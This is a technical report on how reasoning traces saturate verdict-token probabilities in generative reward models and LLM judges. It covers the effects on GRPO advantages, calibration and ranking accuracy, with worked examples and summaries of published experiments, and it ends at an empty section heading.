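# Score resolution and saturation in reward models that reason before judging

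## How a reward model that reasons first produces a score

A reward model assigns a number to a language model's answer to estimate how good a person would find it. Developers use reward models because people can't grade every answer produced during training. Most reward models are themselves language models, and many of the newer ones write out an analysis of the answer, called a reasoning trace, before giving a verdict. The trace can reveal errors that a score alone would miss. But after writing it, the model tends to put nearly all its probability on one verdict, so a score computed from that probability lies near 0 or 1 and may hide real differences between answers. In this report, "saturation" refers to this concentration of probability. How much harm it does depends on how developers extract the score from the model and how they use it.

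### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

Reward models usually learn from preference data. Each example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a human annotator or another AI system preferred.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the uses of a trained reward model. One use is reinforcement learning, in which a language model (the "policy") writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Another is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N responses to the same prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score, without any training of the policy. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the differences between scores.

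The standard way to turn preference labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a latent score $r$, and the probability that a person prefers response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the dataset.

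Suppose a reward model gives one response 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that 82 people in 100 would choose the higher-scoring response. If the annotator chose that response, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is about 1.70, and the next update shrinks the gap. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same losses. As Liu and colleagues point out, the objective constrains only relative differences, so a Bradley–Terry score of 2.0 can't be interpreted on its own.

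The difference between two Bradley–Terry scores can represent the margin, which is the size of the quality difference between the two responses, even though each label records only a winner. A response that 55% of people prefer to another should score about 0.2 higher, and one that 95% prefer should score about 2.9 higher.

### Discriminative and generative reward models

A discriminative reward model is a pretrained language model with its token-predicting layer replaced by a linear layer that outputs one real number. Developers train it with the Bradley–Terry loss or, when answers are either right or wrong, as a binary classifier. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the single number is opaque and that training for a task so unlike next-token prediction can damage what the model learned in pretraining.

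A generative reward model keeps the token-predicting layer and expresses its judgment as text. To compare two responses, *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary next-token training loss, $-\log \pi_\phi(w = l \mid c, x, y_a, y_b)$, where $c$ is an instruction, $x$ the prompt, $y_a$ and $y_b$ the responses, $w$ the verdict token, and $l$ the correct label, "A" or "B". Because the model can still write text, it can also produce a reasoning trace before the verdict.

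*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a word problem to show why a reward model might reason before scoring. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for bundling. He saves $34, but a candidate solution counts the two bundled services as $10 in total and gets $42. A discriminative verifier gave this solution a correctness score of 0.999. The generative verifier's reasoning trace worked through the calculation, identified the wrong line and ended in "No". Its score, averaged over several traces, was 0.0015.

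### Reading a number from text

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a number from the reward model, and there are four common ways to get one from a generative model. Here, $t$ is the reasoning trace and $p(w \mid x, y, t)$ is the probability of verdict token $w$ after that trace.

The plainest method is to parse a number. The instruction asks for a rating from 1 to $K$, the model samples a verdict, and a script picks out the digit:

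$$r_{\text{parsed}} = \text{number}(w), \qquad w \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y, t)$$

There are only $K$ possible scores, and running the model again may return a different one.

Taking the most likely verdict token removes the randomness of that final draw:

$$r_{\text{mode}} = \arg\max_{k}\; p(k \mid x, y, t)$$

The score still has only $K$ values, so answers of slightly different quality often tie.

A token-probability reward skips the discrete choice and uses the probability itself. For a yes/no question about correctness, it is

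$$r_{\text{prob}} = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, t)$$

When the model compares two responses, the same idea gives $p(\text{A} \mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}}, t)$, the probability that $y$ beats a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$. In the version Wang and colleagues describe in the RRC paper, the reference is the policy's own greedy response, which it writes by always picking the most likely next token.

On a rating scale one can instead take the probability-weighted mean:

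$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k \, p(k \mid x, y, t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x, y, t)}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for G-Eval, a framework in which a language model grades text from 1 to 5. The score is the mean of the ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The formula divides by the total probability of the rating tokens because some probability always goes to other tokens. If "No" counts as 0 and "Yes" as 1, the mean is the probability of "Yes", so the token-probability reward is the same calculation on a two-point scale.

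The mean rating can separate answers that have the same mode. For example, a judge might give one answer a 3 with probability 0.15, a 4 with 0.50 and a 5 with 0.35, and give another answer the same three ratings with probabilities 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15. The mode is 4 for both, but the means are 4.2 and 3.8. If a reasoning trace pushes the probability of "4" to 0.99 in both cases, the means are within about 0.02 of each other, so averaging barely separates the answers.

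All of these formulas condition on one particular trace, and this is easy to forget. The judgment distribution for an input, meaning the probabilities of all possible verdicts, properly averages over everything the model might have written first:

$$p(k \mid x, y) = \sum_{t} p(t \mid x, y)\; p(k \mid x, y, t)$$

*G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image and video captions with GPT-4o, uses this decomposition and computes the score from a single trace. This is reasonable when the expected score hardly changes from one trace to the next, as the paper reports for its own experiments, but works badly when traces disagree. For example, if seven traces in ten lead to a "Yes" probability of 0.99 and the other three to 0.01, a single run returns 0.99 or 0.01, while the average is about 0.70.

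Zhang and colleagues estimate that average by sampling $K$ traces, 32 by default:

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, t^{(i)})$$

The score is the average probability of "Yes" across several reasoning traces. This method is called majority voting, although it doesn't count votes. In one algebra example, a trace correctly finds the mistake in a solution and ends in "No", yet the averaged score is 0.438. A good share of the other traces must have favoured "Yes", which a reader couldn't tell from that one trace.

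### One response at a time, or two together

A pointwise judge takes one response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and gives it an absolute score, $R(x, y) = r$, while a pairwise judge takes two responses. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish pairwise scoring, where the judge rates both responses in one pass, from pairwise ranking, where it only names the better one, $R(x, y_1, y_2) = y^*$.

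Scoring eight responses pointwise takes eight calls and gives each response its own number. Comparing every pair takes 28 calls and produces wins and losses that still have to be converted into rewards. But a pairwise judge sees the competing answer and doesn't need to apply the same standard across calls. Which format gives better judgments seems to depend on the judge. In experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o did better with pairs, while smaller models often did better with single responses.

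Pairwise judging introduces position bias, a tendency to favour whichever response is in a particular place in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders and average the results. If a response wins with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, the corrected probability is 0.675. This correction is much cruder when the probabilities are saturated. A response that gets 0.99 when it comes first and 0.02 when it comes second averages 0.505, which looks like a close call between two good answers, although the scores show only that the judge picks whichever response comes first.

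### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Papers on this subject report several quantities that sound alike, and a good result on one of them says little about the rest.

The spread of a reward model's scores is how far apart it places different answers to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this spread as the variance of the reward over responses that the policy is likely to write. The variance equals half the expected squared difference between two random responses' scores. Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so variances from different reward models are comparable only when the rewards are on a common scale.

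The width of the judgment distribution is the standard deviation of the verdict for a single response, which Wang, Zhang and Choi report after rescaling ratings to run from 0 to 1. For a yes/no verdict, the width is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.1 when $p = 0.99$. A narrow width doesn't imply a small spread across responses. For example, a judge that always gives one essay a 9, another a 6 and a third a 3 has zero width for each essay, but its scores are well spread. On a yes/no scale, however, zero width leaves only two possible scores, so saturation hurts a token-probability reward more than it hurts a nine-point rating.

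Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are correct. Wang, Zhang and Choi measure calibration by mean squared error against human labels, because its expected value is lowest when the stated probability matches the true one. This error also falls when a judge gets better at telling good answers from bad, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Good calibration isn't enough to make a verifier useful. A verifier that outputs 0.5 for every solution is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the solutions are correct, but it can't distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

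Most benchmarks report ranking accuracy, the fraction of response pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, which ignores how far apart the scores are. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Bradley–Terry probabilities to show that a model can choose the right response with dangerously low confidence and still get full credit for accuracy. Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result, that the time a policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward raised to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this lower bound ten times as long, however accurate the ranking. In a simplified setting where every possible output has its own adjustable parameter, they show that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising true quality than one that gets almost every pair wrong.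 The proofs assume exact gradients and vanishingly small training steps, but their experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with the proofs.

A saturated judge can rank responses perfectly while losing the margins between them. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 10, 7, 4 and 1, and the judge scores them 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.002. All six pairs are in the right order, but the true gaps are equal, while the scores make the top three look nearly identical and the fourth far worse. Best-of-N would still pick the right response, provided the order holds. With gaps of 0.001, a fresh set of reasoning traces could easily reorder the top three.

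Extreme scores can be appropriate. Suppose four solutions to an arithmetic problem get 0.999, 0.998, 0.002 and 0.001, and the first two are correct and the last two wrong. If only correctness matters, there are no finer differences for the scores to miss. The 0.0015 for Tim's cable sum is justified for the same reason. So a histogram with peaks at 0 and 1 doesn't show by itself that a judge has poor resolution, meaning that its scores can't reliably distinguish small differences in quality. Showing that requires responses whose quality differs by degrees. A large spread doesn't prove good resolution either, since random numbers also have a large spread.

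In the RRC paper, Wang and colleagues give two separate requirements for rewards in reinforcement learning. Better responses must get higher rewards (order preservation), and the difference in reward should be proportional to the difference in quality (margin awareness). The saturated judge above preserves order, but its score differences are far from proportional to the differences in quality.

### GRPO's advantage

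Whether lost margins affect training depends on what the algorithm does with the scores. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments) and compares each reward with the rest of its group:

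$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

When the reward applies to the whole response, every token in response $i$ gets the same group-normalised advantage, $A_i$. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable.

For true qualities of 10, 7, 4 and 1, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The saturated scores of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.002 rank the responses in the same order, but their advantages are 0.580, 0.577, 0.575 and −1.732. The best response's advantage is now barely larger than the third-best's, which has changed from negative to positive, so training reinforces a response that it should discourage.

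GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the advantages. *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (2026), a paper on image generation, notes this scale-invariance and writes the denominator as $\max\{\text{std}, \varepsilon\}$ to prevent division by zero. Compressing the scores uniformly is therefore harmless in principle. Scores of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996 yield the same advantages as 10, 7, 4 and 1, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

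Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges noise as well as real differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias in which the standard deviation is small, and the advantages grow, when nearly all the answers to a question are correct or nearly all are wrong. If four saturated scores differ by a thousandth only because of how each trace was worded, GRPO scales those differences up to the usual size of an advantage and trains on them as if they were real differences in quality. If the scores are exactly equal, every advantage is zero and the reward from that group provides no training signal.

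## A pointwise model trained on HelpSteer3: how token probabilities saturate

Wang and colleagues report a direct measurement of saturation in an appendix to the RRC paper. They trained a pointwise generative reward model on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and had it write a reasoning trace before each verdict. Then they recorded the probabilities of the final label token:

| Probability | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.9–1.0 |
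|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts | 42.3% | 11.7% | 46.0% |

About 88% of the probabilities lie in the outermost fifth of the scale.

The model learned to generate a quality label $z$ (the paper's examples are 1, 2 and 3) for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,z)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x, y)\right]$$

The score is a reward based on the token probability of $z^+$, the label for a positive judgment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the peaks occur because the reasoning often determines the final token.

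The explanation is plausible, but the table can't establish it. Wang and colleagues give no figures for the same model without reasoning, so the peaks could come from the fine-tuning or the labels instead. They also don't report the sample size or the accuracy within each bin. If nearly all the responses above 0.9 were good, the confidence would be justified. The 0.9–1.0 bin includes both a probability of 0.91, which means odds of about 10 to 1, and a probability of 0.9999, which means odds of about 10,000 to 1. The table doesn't show whether the order of scores within that bin is meaningful.

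It's also unclear where the pointwise labels came from. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). None of the dataset's 40,476 comparisons gives a response an absolute grade, and the RRC paper doesn't describe how they were converted into pointwise labels. Calling each winner good and each loser bad would fit the nearly equal peaks, but labels of 1, 2 and 3 suggest a different method.

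How bad the 11.7% looks depends on the conversion. If responses are labeled as winners and losers, a decent response is labeled good when paired with a weak one and bad when paired with a strong one, and a pointwise model never sees the other response. The right probability for many middling responses would then be near 0.5, so having so few probabilities in the middle would be a sign of overconfidence. But the ratings in three of the dataset's four parts peak near −2 and +2 ("better", not "slightly better"), so many of the winners may have been clearly better.

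The closest thing to a control is in the paper's reinforcement learning runs, which used pairwise reward models. Removing the reasoning raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of chat prompts, from 31.4% to 32.4% with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and lowered it from 35.8% to 35.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These differences are small, and they combine two possible effects, since a judge that stops reasoning may become both less saturated and less accurate.

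### Evidence that the trace settles the verdict

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes the same clustering in a verifier that reasons about the steps of a solution, but explains it differently, saying that the probabilities of tokens like "yes" and "no" are naturally very high or very low. This explanation is incomplete, because a model trained on cases where people disagree can learn intermediate probabilities for the same tokens.

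The best evidence for Wang and colleagues' explanation comes from models that answer questions about images. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) took the reasoning traces Qwen3-VL-8B had written for 3,900 questions, masked every mention of the answer the model eventually gave, and recomputed the probability of that answer. They then scored how well these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The score was 0.141 with the original traces and 0.475 with the masked ones, almost as good as the 0.498 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised the score only to 0.210.

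The answers stayed fixed, so a change in accuracy can't explain the recovery. Length can't explain the high confidence either, since longer traces had lower confidence. The results were less clear on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems, where even masking random tokens did a lot of damage, perhaps because it broke the derivations.

Text models show a similar pattern. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning first made models more confident in the option they chose, and that the increase was larger when the option was wrong. None of these models was a reward model, but a verifier's "Yes" also answers a question, and I see no reason why the effect would not apply to it.

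### Where the uncertainty goes

A trace that settles the verdict doesn't necessarily remove the model's uncertainty. It can move the uncertainty to an earlier point, the choice of which trace to write. Let $p_t = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, t)$, and let $\bar p$ be the probability of "Yes" in the judgment distribution, which averages over traces. Count "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. The law of total variance then gives

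$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total variance}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\left[p_t(1-p_t)\right]}_{\text{within a trace}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_t(p_t)}_{\text{between traces}}$$

The within-trace term measures the uncertainty that remains at the verdict token once the trace is complete. The between-trace term measures how much the verdict probability varies across traces.

If a judge that doesn't reason gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7, the total variance is 0.21, all of it at the verdict token. If the judge reasons first, 70% of its traces might end with a "Yes" probability of 0.98 and the other 30% with 0.02. The average is then 0.692 and the total variance is 0.213, both close to their earlier values. But the within-trace variance is only 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.020, while the between-trace variance is 0.194. About 91% of the variance now lies between traces, where a single reading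 of the token can't reveal it.

Reasoning can also reduce the total. If the model finds the same arithmetic error each time it reasons, $\bar p$ is close to 0 and both terms are small. A histogram of single readings has peaks at the extremes whether the traces agree or contradict each other, which also makes the HelpSteer3 table hard to interpret.

Welch and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. On MathVista, reasoning cut the ranking score of the answer's probability from 0.432 to 0.219 but raised the score for agreement among ten sampled answers from 0.345 to 0.684. We would expect this if the useful information had moved from the token to the differences between traces. However, on a pet-breed naming task, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, the agreement score also fell.

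Reasoning doesn't seem to make models worse at estimating their own uncertainty. The problem is specific to the probability of the final token. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence in words, and found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings.

### How training pushes the token to an extreme

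If ten training examples have equally good responses, but seven are labeled "Yes" and three "No", a model without reasoning traces can't tell them apart and gives each the same probability $p$ of "Yes". The loss is $-7\ln p - 3\ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.7$.

Now add to each example an explanation by the person who chose the label. Seven explanations end in praise and three in a serious complaint. After praise the label is always "Yes", so the loss on those seven examples is $-7 \ln p$, which keeps falling until $p = 1$. Write $p = \sigma(s)$, where $s$ is the gap between the logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) of "Yes" and "No". The loss per example is then

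$$-\ln \sigma(s) = \ln(1 + e^{-s})$$

This has no minimum at any finite $s$. Each update widens the gap, although the steps shrink in proportion to $1 - p$. After a complaint, the same process drives $p$ towards 0. If training goes well, the model reflects the 70/30 split only in how often it writes praise.

Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3's human-written feedback and comparisons as reasoning traces for their generative reward models. Annotators already know what they chose when they write a justification. The dataset's makers also discarded outlying ratings and dropped examples with large remaining disagreements, which removed some of the uncertainty from the data before training.

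Reinforcement learning can saturate a judge in another way. Suppose the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. After some trace, "Yes" is correct with probability $q$ and the judge chooses it with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-q) + p(2q-1)$$

The expected reward is linear in $p$, so the best value of $p is always 0 or 1, except when $q$ is exactly 0.5. With $q = 0.7$, matching it with $p = 0.7$ gives an average reward of 0.58, while $p = 1$ gives 0.70. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) changes this incentive toward extreme probabilities by having the model state a confidence and adding a term based on its squared error, so that the expected reward is highest when the confidence equals the true chance of being right.

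### One reading per response

Consider two responses to the same prompt. The judge's traces end favourably 70% of the time for response 1 and 60% of the time for response 2, and the token probability is always 0.98 or 0.02. The averages are 0.692 and 0.596, so the judge does, overall, prefer response 1. With one independent reading of each, the possible results are:

- Response 1 scores higher with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%.
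- Response 1 scores lower with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%.
- They tie with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%.

More than half the readings show no difference, and 39% of the rest rank the pair in the wrong order. A judge that put 0.70 and 0.60 directly on the verdict token would order the pair correctly every time. Averaging over many traces would also recover the correct order, but it would take more computation.

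The scores tie exactly because only two values are allowed. A real judge would more likely return scores such as 0.981 and 0.979, and the effect of that small difference depends on the training algorithm.

### Tiny differences, full-sized updates

Suppose four responses get favourable traces and score 0.991, 0.993, 0.992 and 0.994. Their mean is 0.9925 and their standard deviation is about 0.0011, so GRPO gives them advantages of about −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. These advantages produce full-sized updates even if the score differences are only noise.

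This is more pronounced in smaller groups. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so a gap of 0.001 and a gap of 0.9 both give advantages of +1 and −1.

The division enlarges signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make the ordering within a group any less reliable. But it gives a group whose differences are all noise as much weight as a group with real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the gradient estimate for a prompt, and the bound is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. If the standard deviation of the rewards falls to a tenth and the noise stays the same, the bound rises a hundredfold. Whether the ratio gets worse in practice has to be measured, because saturation may well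 compress the noise too.

Some experiments support the worry. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the policy's answers when the reward was a noisy Bradley–Terry-style one, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation systems whose reward is the fraction of people who named an item, and shows that one vote out of 40 can receive the same advantage as a unanimous choice. The paper calls this amplification a worst case. One of its training runs diverged after about 850 steps, but a run with a different model and a control on length trained normally.

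The amplification should also be rare in groups where the traces disagree. If each of eight responses has a 70% chance of a favourable trace, all eight get one only about 6% of the time. In most other groups, the difference between scores near 0 and scores near 1 is much larger than the differences of thousandths, and the main source of noise is which trace the judge wrote. At a 95% chance per response, about 66% of groups are entirely favourable, so the amplification matters most on prompts the policy already handles well.

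Adding other rewards can have the opposite effect. In their runs with a reasoning policy, Wang and colleagues added 1 to the reward of each response in the required format. If the fourth response above missed that bonus, its reward would be about 1 lower than the others', and differences in the thousandths would barely affect the update.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation is a risky fix. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits the division with making training more stable. In *GDPO* (2026), which trained models to call software tools with separate rewards for correctness and format, removing the division cut the rate of correctly formatted output from 76% to 0%. Without it, a saturated group would also produce almost no update, so the model would learn little from the group's small score differences even if they were real.

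### Log-odds and temperature

If the order inside the peak is real, rescaling the probabilities might make it usable. The log-odds of a verdict, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the logit gap $s$ when there are only two options. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 have log-odds of 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, which are almost evenly spaced. Used as GRPO rewards, the probabilities give advantages of −1.41, 0.60 and 0.81. The log-odds give −1.23, 0.01 and 1.22, which puts the top two responses much further apart.

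Taking log-odds hardly changes the advantages when the scores are already close together. The log-odds of 0.991, 0.993, 0.992 and 0.994 give advantages of −1.28, 0.38, −0.50 and 1.40, close to those computed from the scores themselves.

Temperature scaling divides the logit gap by a constant $T$ before converting it to a probability, $p_T = \sigma(s/T)$. Developers usually choose $T$ using labelled data to improve calibration. With $T = 5$, the judge's 0.98 becomes 0.685 and its 0.02 becomes 0.315. The score from a favourable reading of response 1 now looks like an accurate estimate of its 70%. But a favourable reading of response 2 also scores 0.685, and the chances of 28%, 18% and 54% don't change. Neither method can reorder two readings or separate equal ones, because each applies the same increasing function to every score.

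Published tests are consistent with the algebra. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled the saved yes/no logits of models judging whether one thing directly causes another. A higher temperature improved Gemma-31B's calibration but barely changed how well it ranked true causal links above false ones. For judges that compare two texts, *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) found that adjusting the temperature removed almost all the miscalibration without changing any decision. The adjustment only multiplied the resulting Bradley–Terry scores by a constant, which GRPO would cancel.

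Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, come closest to answering whether the small differences carry information in judges that write an analysis first. They had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against a source document and return its analysis and verdict in a structured format. On three public datasets, at least 99.4% of the verdict probabilities exceeded 0.999. The AUROC, which is the chance that a correct verdict has a higher probability than an incorrect one, was 0.371 for news summaries, 0.523 for claims checked against Wikipedia and 0.511 for scientific claims, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They argue that Platt scaling, which fits a shifted and rescaled version of the log-odds to labelled outcomes, would recover nothing because no variation remains.

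That reason seems too strong. If the probabilities didn't vary, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. On the summaries it was 0.371, which means the judge tended to be more certain when it was wrong. On some of the company's internal tests, the same model tended to be more certain when it was right, with an AUROC of 0.716 for checking claims about job seekers and 0.840 for judging whether skills were relevant. (A higher figure of 0.912 on another test rests on about six errors.) The remaining differences in probability can therefore carry information, but its direction varies by task, and a developer would need labelled examples from each task to know how to interpret them.

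Even a good AUROC here would only show that the probabilities help identify wrong verdicts, while a reward has to grade responses that may all deserve a "Yes". HelpSteer3 would allow a more direct test because its annotators distinguished "slightly better" from "much better". One could take pairs where both responses score above 0.9 and check whether the gap in log-odds grows with the annotators' margin and persists when the judge writes new traces.

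## Off-the-shelf judges with and without written reasoning

The HelpSteer3 measurement was made only with reasoning, so it couldn't show how much of the saturation the reasoning caused. In March 2025, Wang, Zhang and Choi compared four existing judges with and without reasoning. They prompted each judge either to state its verdict at once or to write a brief explanation first, and read the probabilities of the verdict tokens in both cases.

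Wang, Zhang and Choi used four 2024 models as judges: GPT-4o (the August version), Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. They trained none of them for the study, although Prometheus's developers had already fine-tuned it for grading. They tested each judge in three formats: pointwise scoring from 1 to 9, pairwise scoring on the same scale, and pairwise ranking. In the pairwise formats, they presented every pair in both orders.

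Two benchmarks supplied the human preferences. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. MT-Bench has 1,814 comparisons, but the accuracy figures use only the 1,132 on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge scores 1 point for picking the right winner, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the wrong winner. Keeping only unanimous pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes many of the close calls, where resolution matters most.

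### How far the distribution narrows

The table gives the average width of the judgment distribution, as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge and format | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pointwise scoring | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise scoring | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
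| GPT-4o, pairwise ranking | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pointwise scoring | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise scoring | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise ranking | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

Reasoning narrowed the distribution in all twelve comparisons. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, the width of GPT-4o's distribution fell from about 0.8 of a rating point to about 0.3, where one point on the nine-point scale equals 0.125 after rescaling.

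The drop is most extreme in GPT-4o's pairwise ranking, where the width falls from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. If the judge split its probability the same way on every pair, the losing response would have about 4 chances in a thousand without reasoning and 4 in a million with it. GPT-4o was therefore close to saturated on most pairs even without reasoning. The average could also hide a mixture, since a judge that was evenly split on 13% of pairs and certain about the rest would also have a width of 0.065. Llama stayed much less certain, with the equivalent of about 11% on the losing response without reasoning and 5% after it.

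These widths come from one trace per prompt, because the judges wrote their explanations by greedy decoding. The figures with reasoning therefore cover only the within-trace part of the variance decomposition. Wang, Zhang and Choi interpret the result similarly, saying that the judge loses its initial uncertainty when it commits to one line of reasoning. The experiment can't show how much of that uncertainty would reappear as disagreement between traces.

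*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports the same narrowing in three models newer than the 2024 ones. The models rated videos on a scale from 1 to 5, and the paper measured the share of the rating tokens' probability that went to the most likely rating. With thinking enabled, this share was typically very close to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3 Omni. With thinking off, or at its minimum setting for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the probabilities were more spread out. This replicates the effect on the distribution's width, but a narrower distribution isn't necessarily less accurate.

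### What the narrowing costs

To find out whether the lost width contained useful information, Wang, Zhang and Choi read each distribution in two ways, by its mode (the most likely rating) and by its probability-weighted mean. These are the RewardBench accuracies for pointwise scoring, in per cent:

| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mode, without | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
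| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points with the mode and 6.5 points with the mean. If writing an explanation simply made these judges worse at judging, the two gains should be about equal. Most of the gain with the mean therefore came from the spread of probabilities around the most likely rating, which the mode ignores and the explanation had narrowed. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the narrowing loses information about quality.

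How much a score distribution narrows is a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. Reasoning cut the width of GPT-4o's pointwise distribution by 62% and Llama's by 41%, yet accuracy using the mean score fell by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o and by 6.6 for Llama. GPT-4o's explanations may have been good enough to offset most of the loss from narrowing, since its accuracy using the mode was 1.1 points higher with them.

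The narrowed distributions also kept some useful information. After reasoning, the mean was still more accurate than the mode by 2.3 points for GPT-4o, 3.1 for Llama and 3.4 for Mistral. Prometheus was the exception, as its mean led by 9.2 points without reasoning but only 0.3 with it. Prometheus's developers trained it to write feedback before a score, and training on explanations followed by labels pushes the label token towards an extreme. That could explain the result, but accuracy figures can't confirm it.

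Across the study, the mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases, where a case is one combination of judge, format, prompt type and test category. The advantage is widespread, but the cases are not independent tests, because they reuse the same four judges and many of the same pairs. In the two scoring formats, judges using the mean did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

*TrustJudge* (2025) gives a formal argument for the same preference: two different distributions can share a mode while their expected scores still differ.

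The mean discards information too, because two distributions with the same mean can have very different shapes. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried several other ways of comparing ratings, including a risk-averse mean that subtracts the lower semi-deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\mathbb{E}[X] - X,\, 0)^2\right]}$$

If the judge puts all its probability on a rating of 7, the risk-averse score is also 7. If it splits the probability equally between 5 and 9, the average is still 7, but the risk-averse score is about 5.6. On RewardBench without reasoning, risk-averse scoring raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama. These gains are small, and the method subtracts almost nothing from the score when nearly all the probability is on one rating.

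### Ties and finer scales

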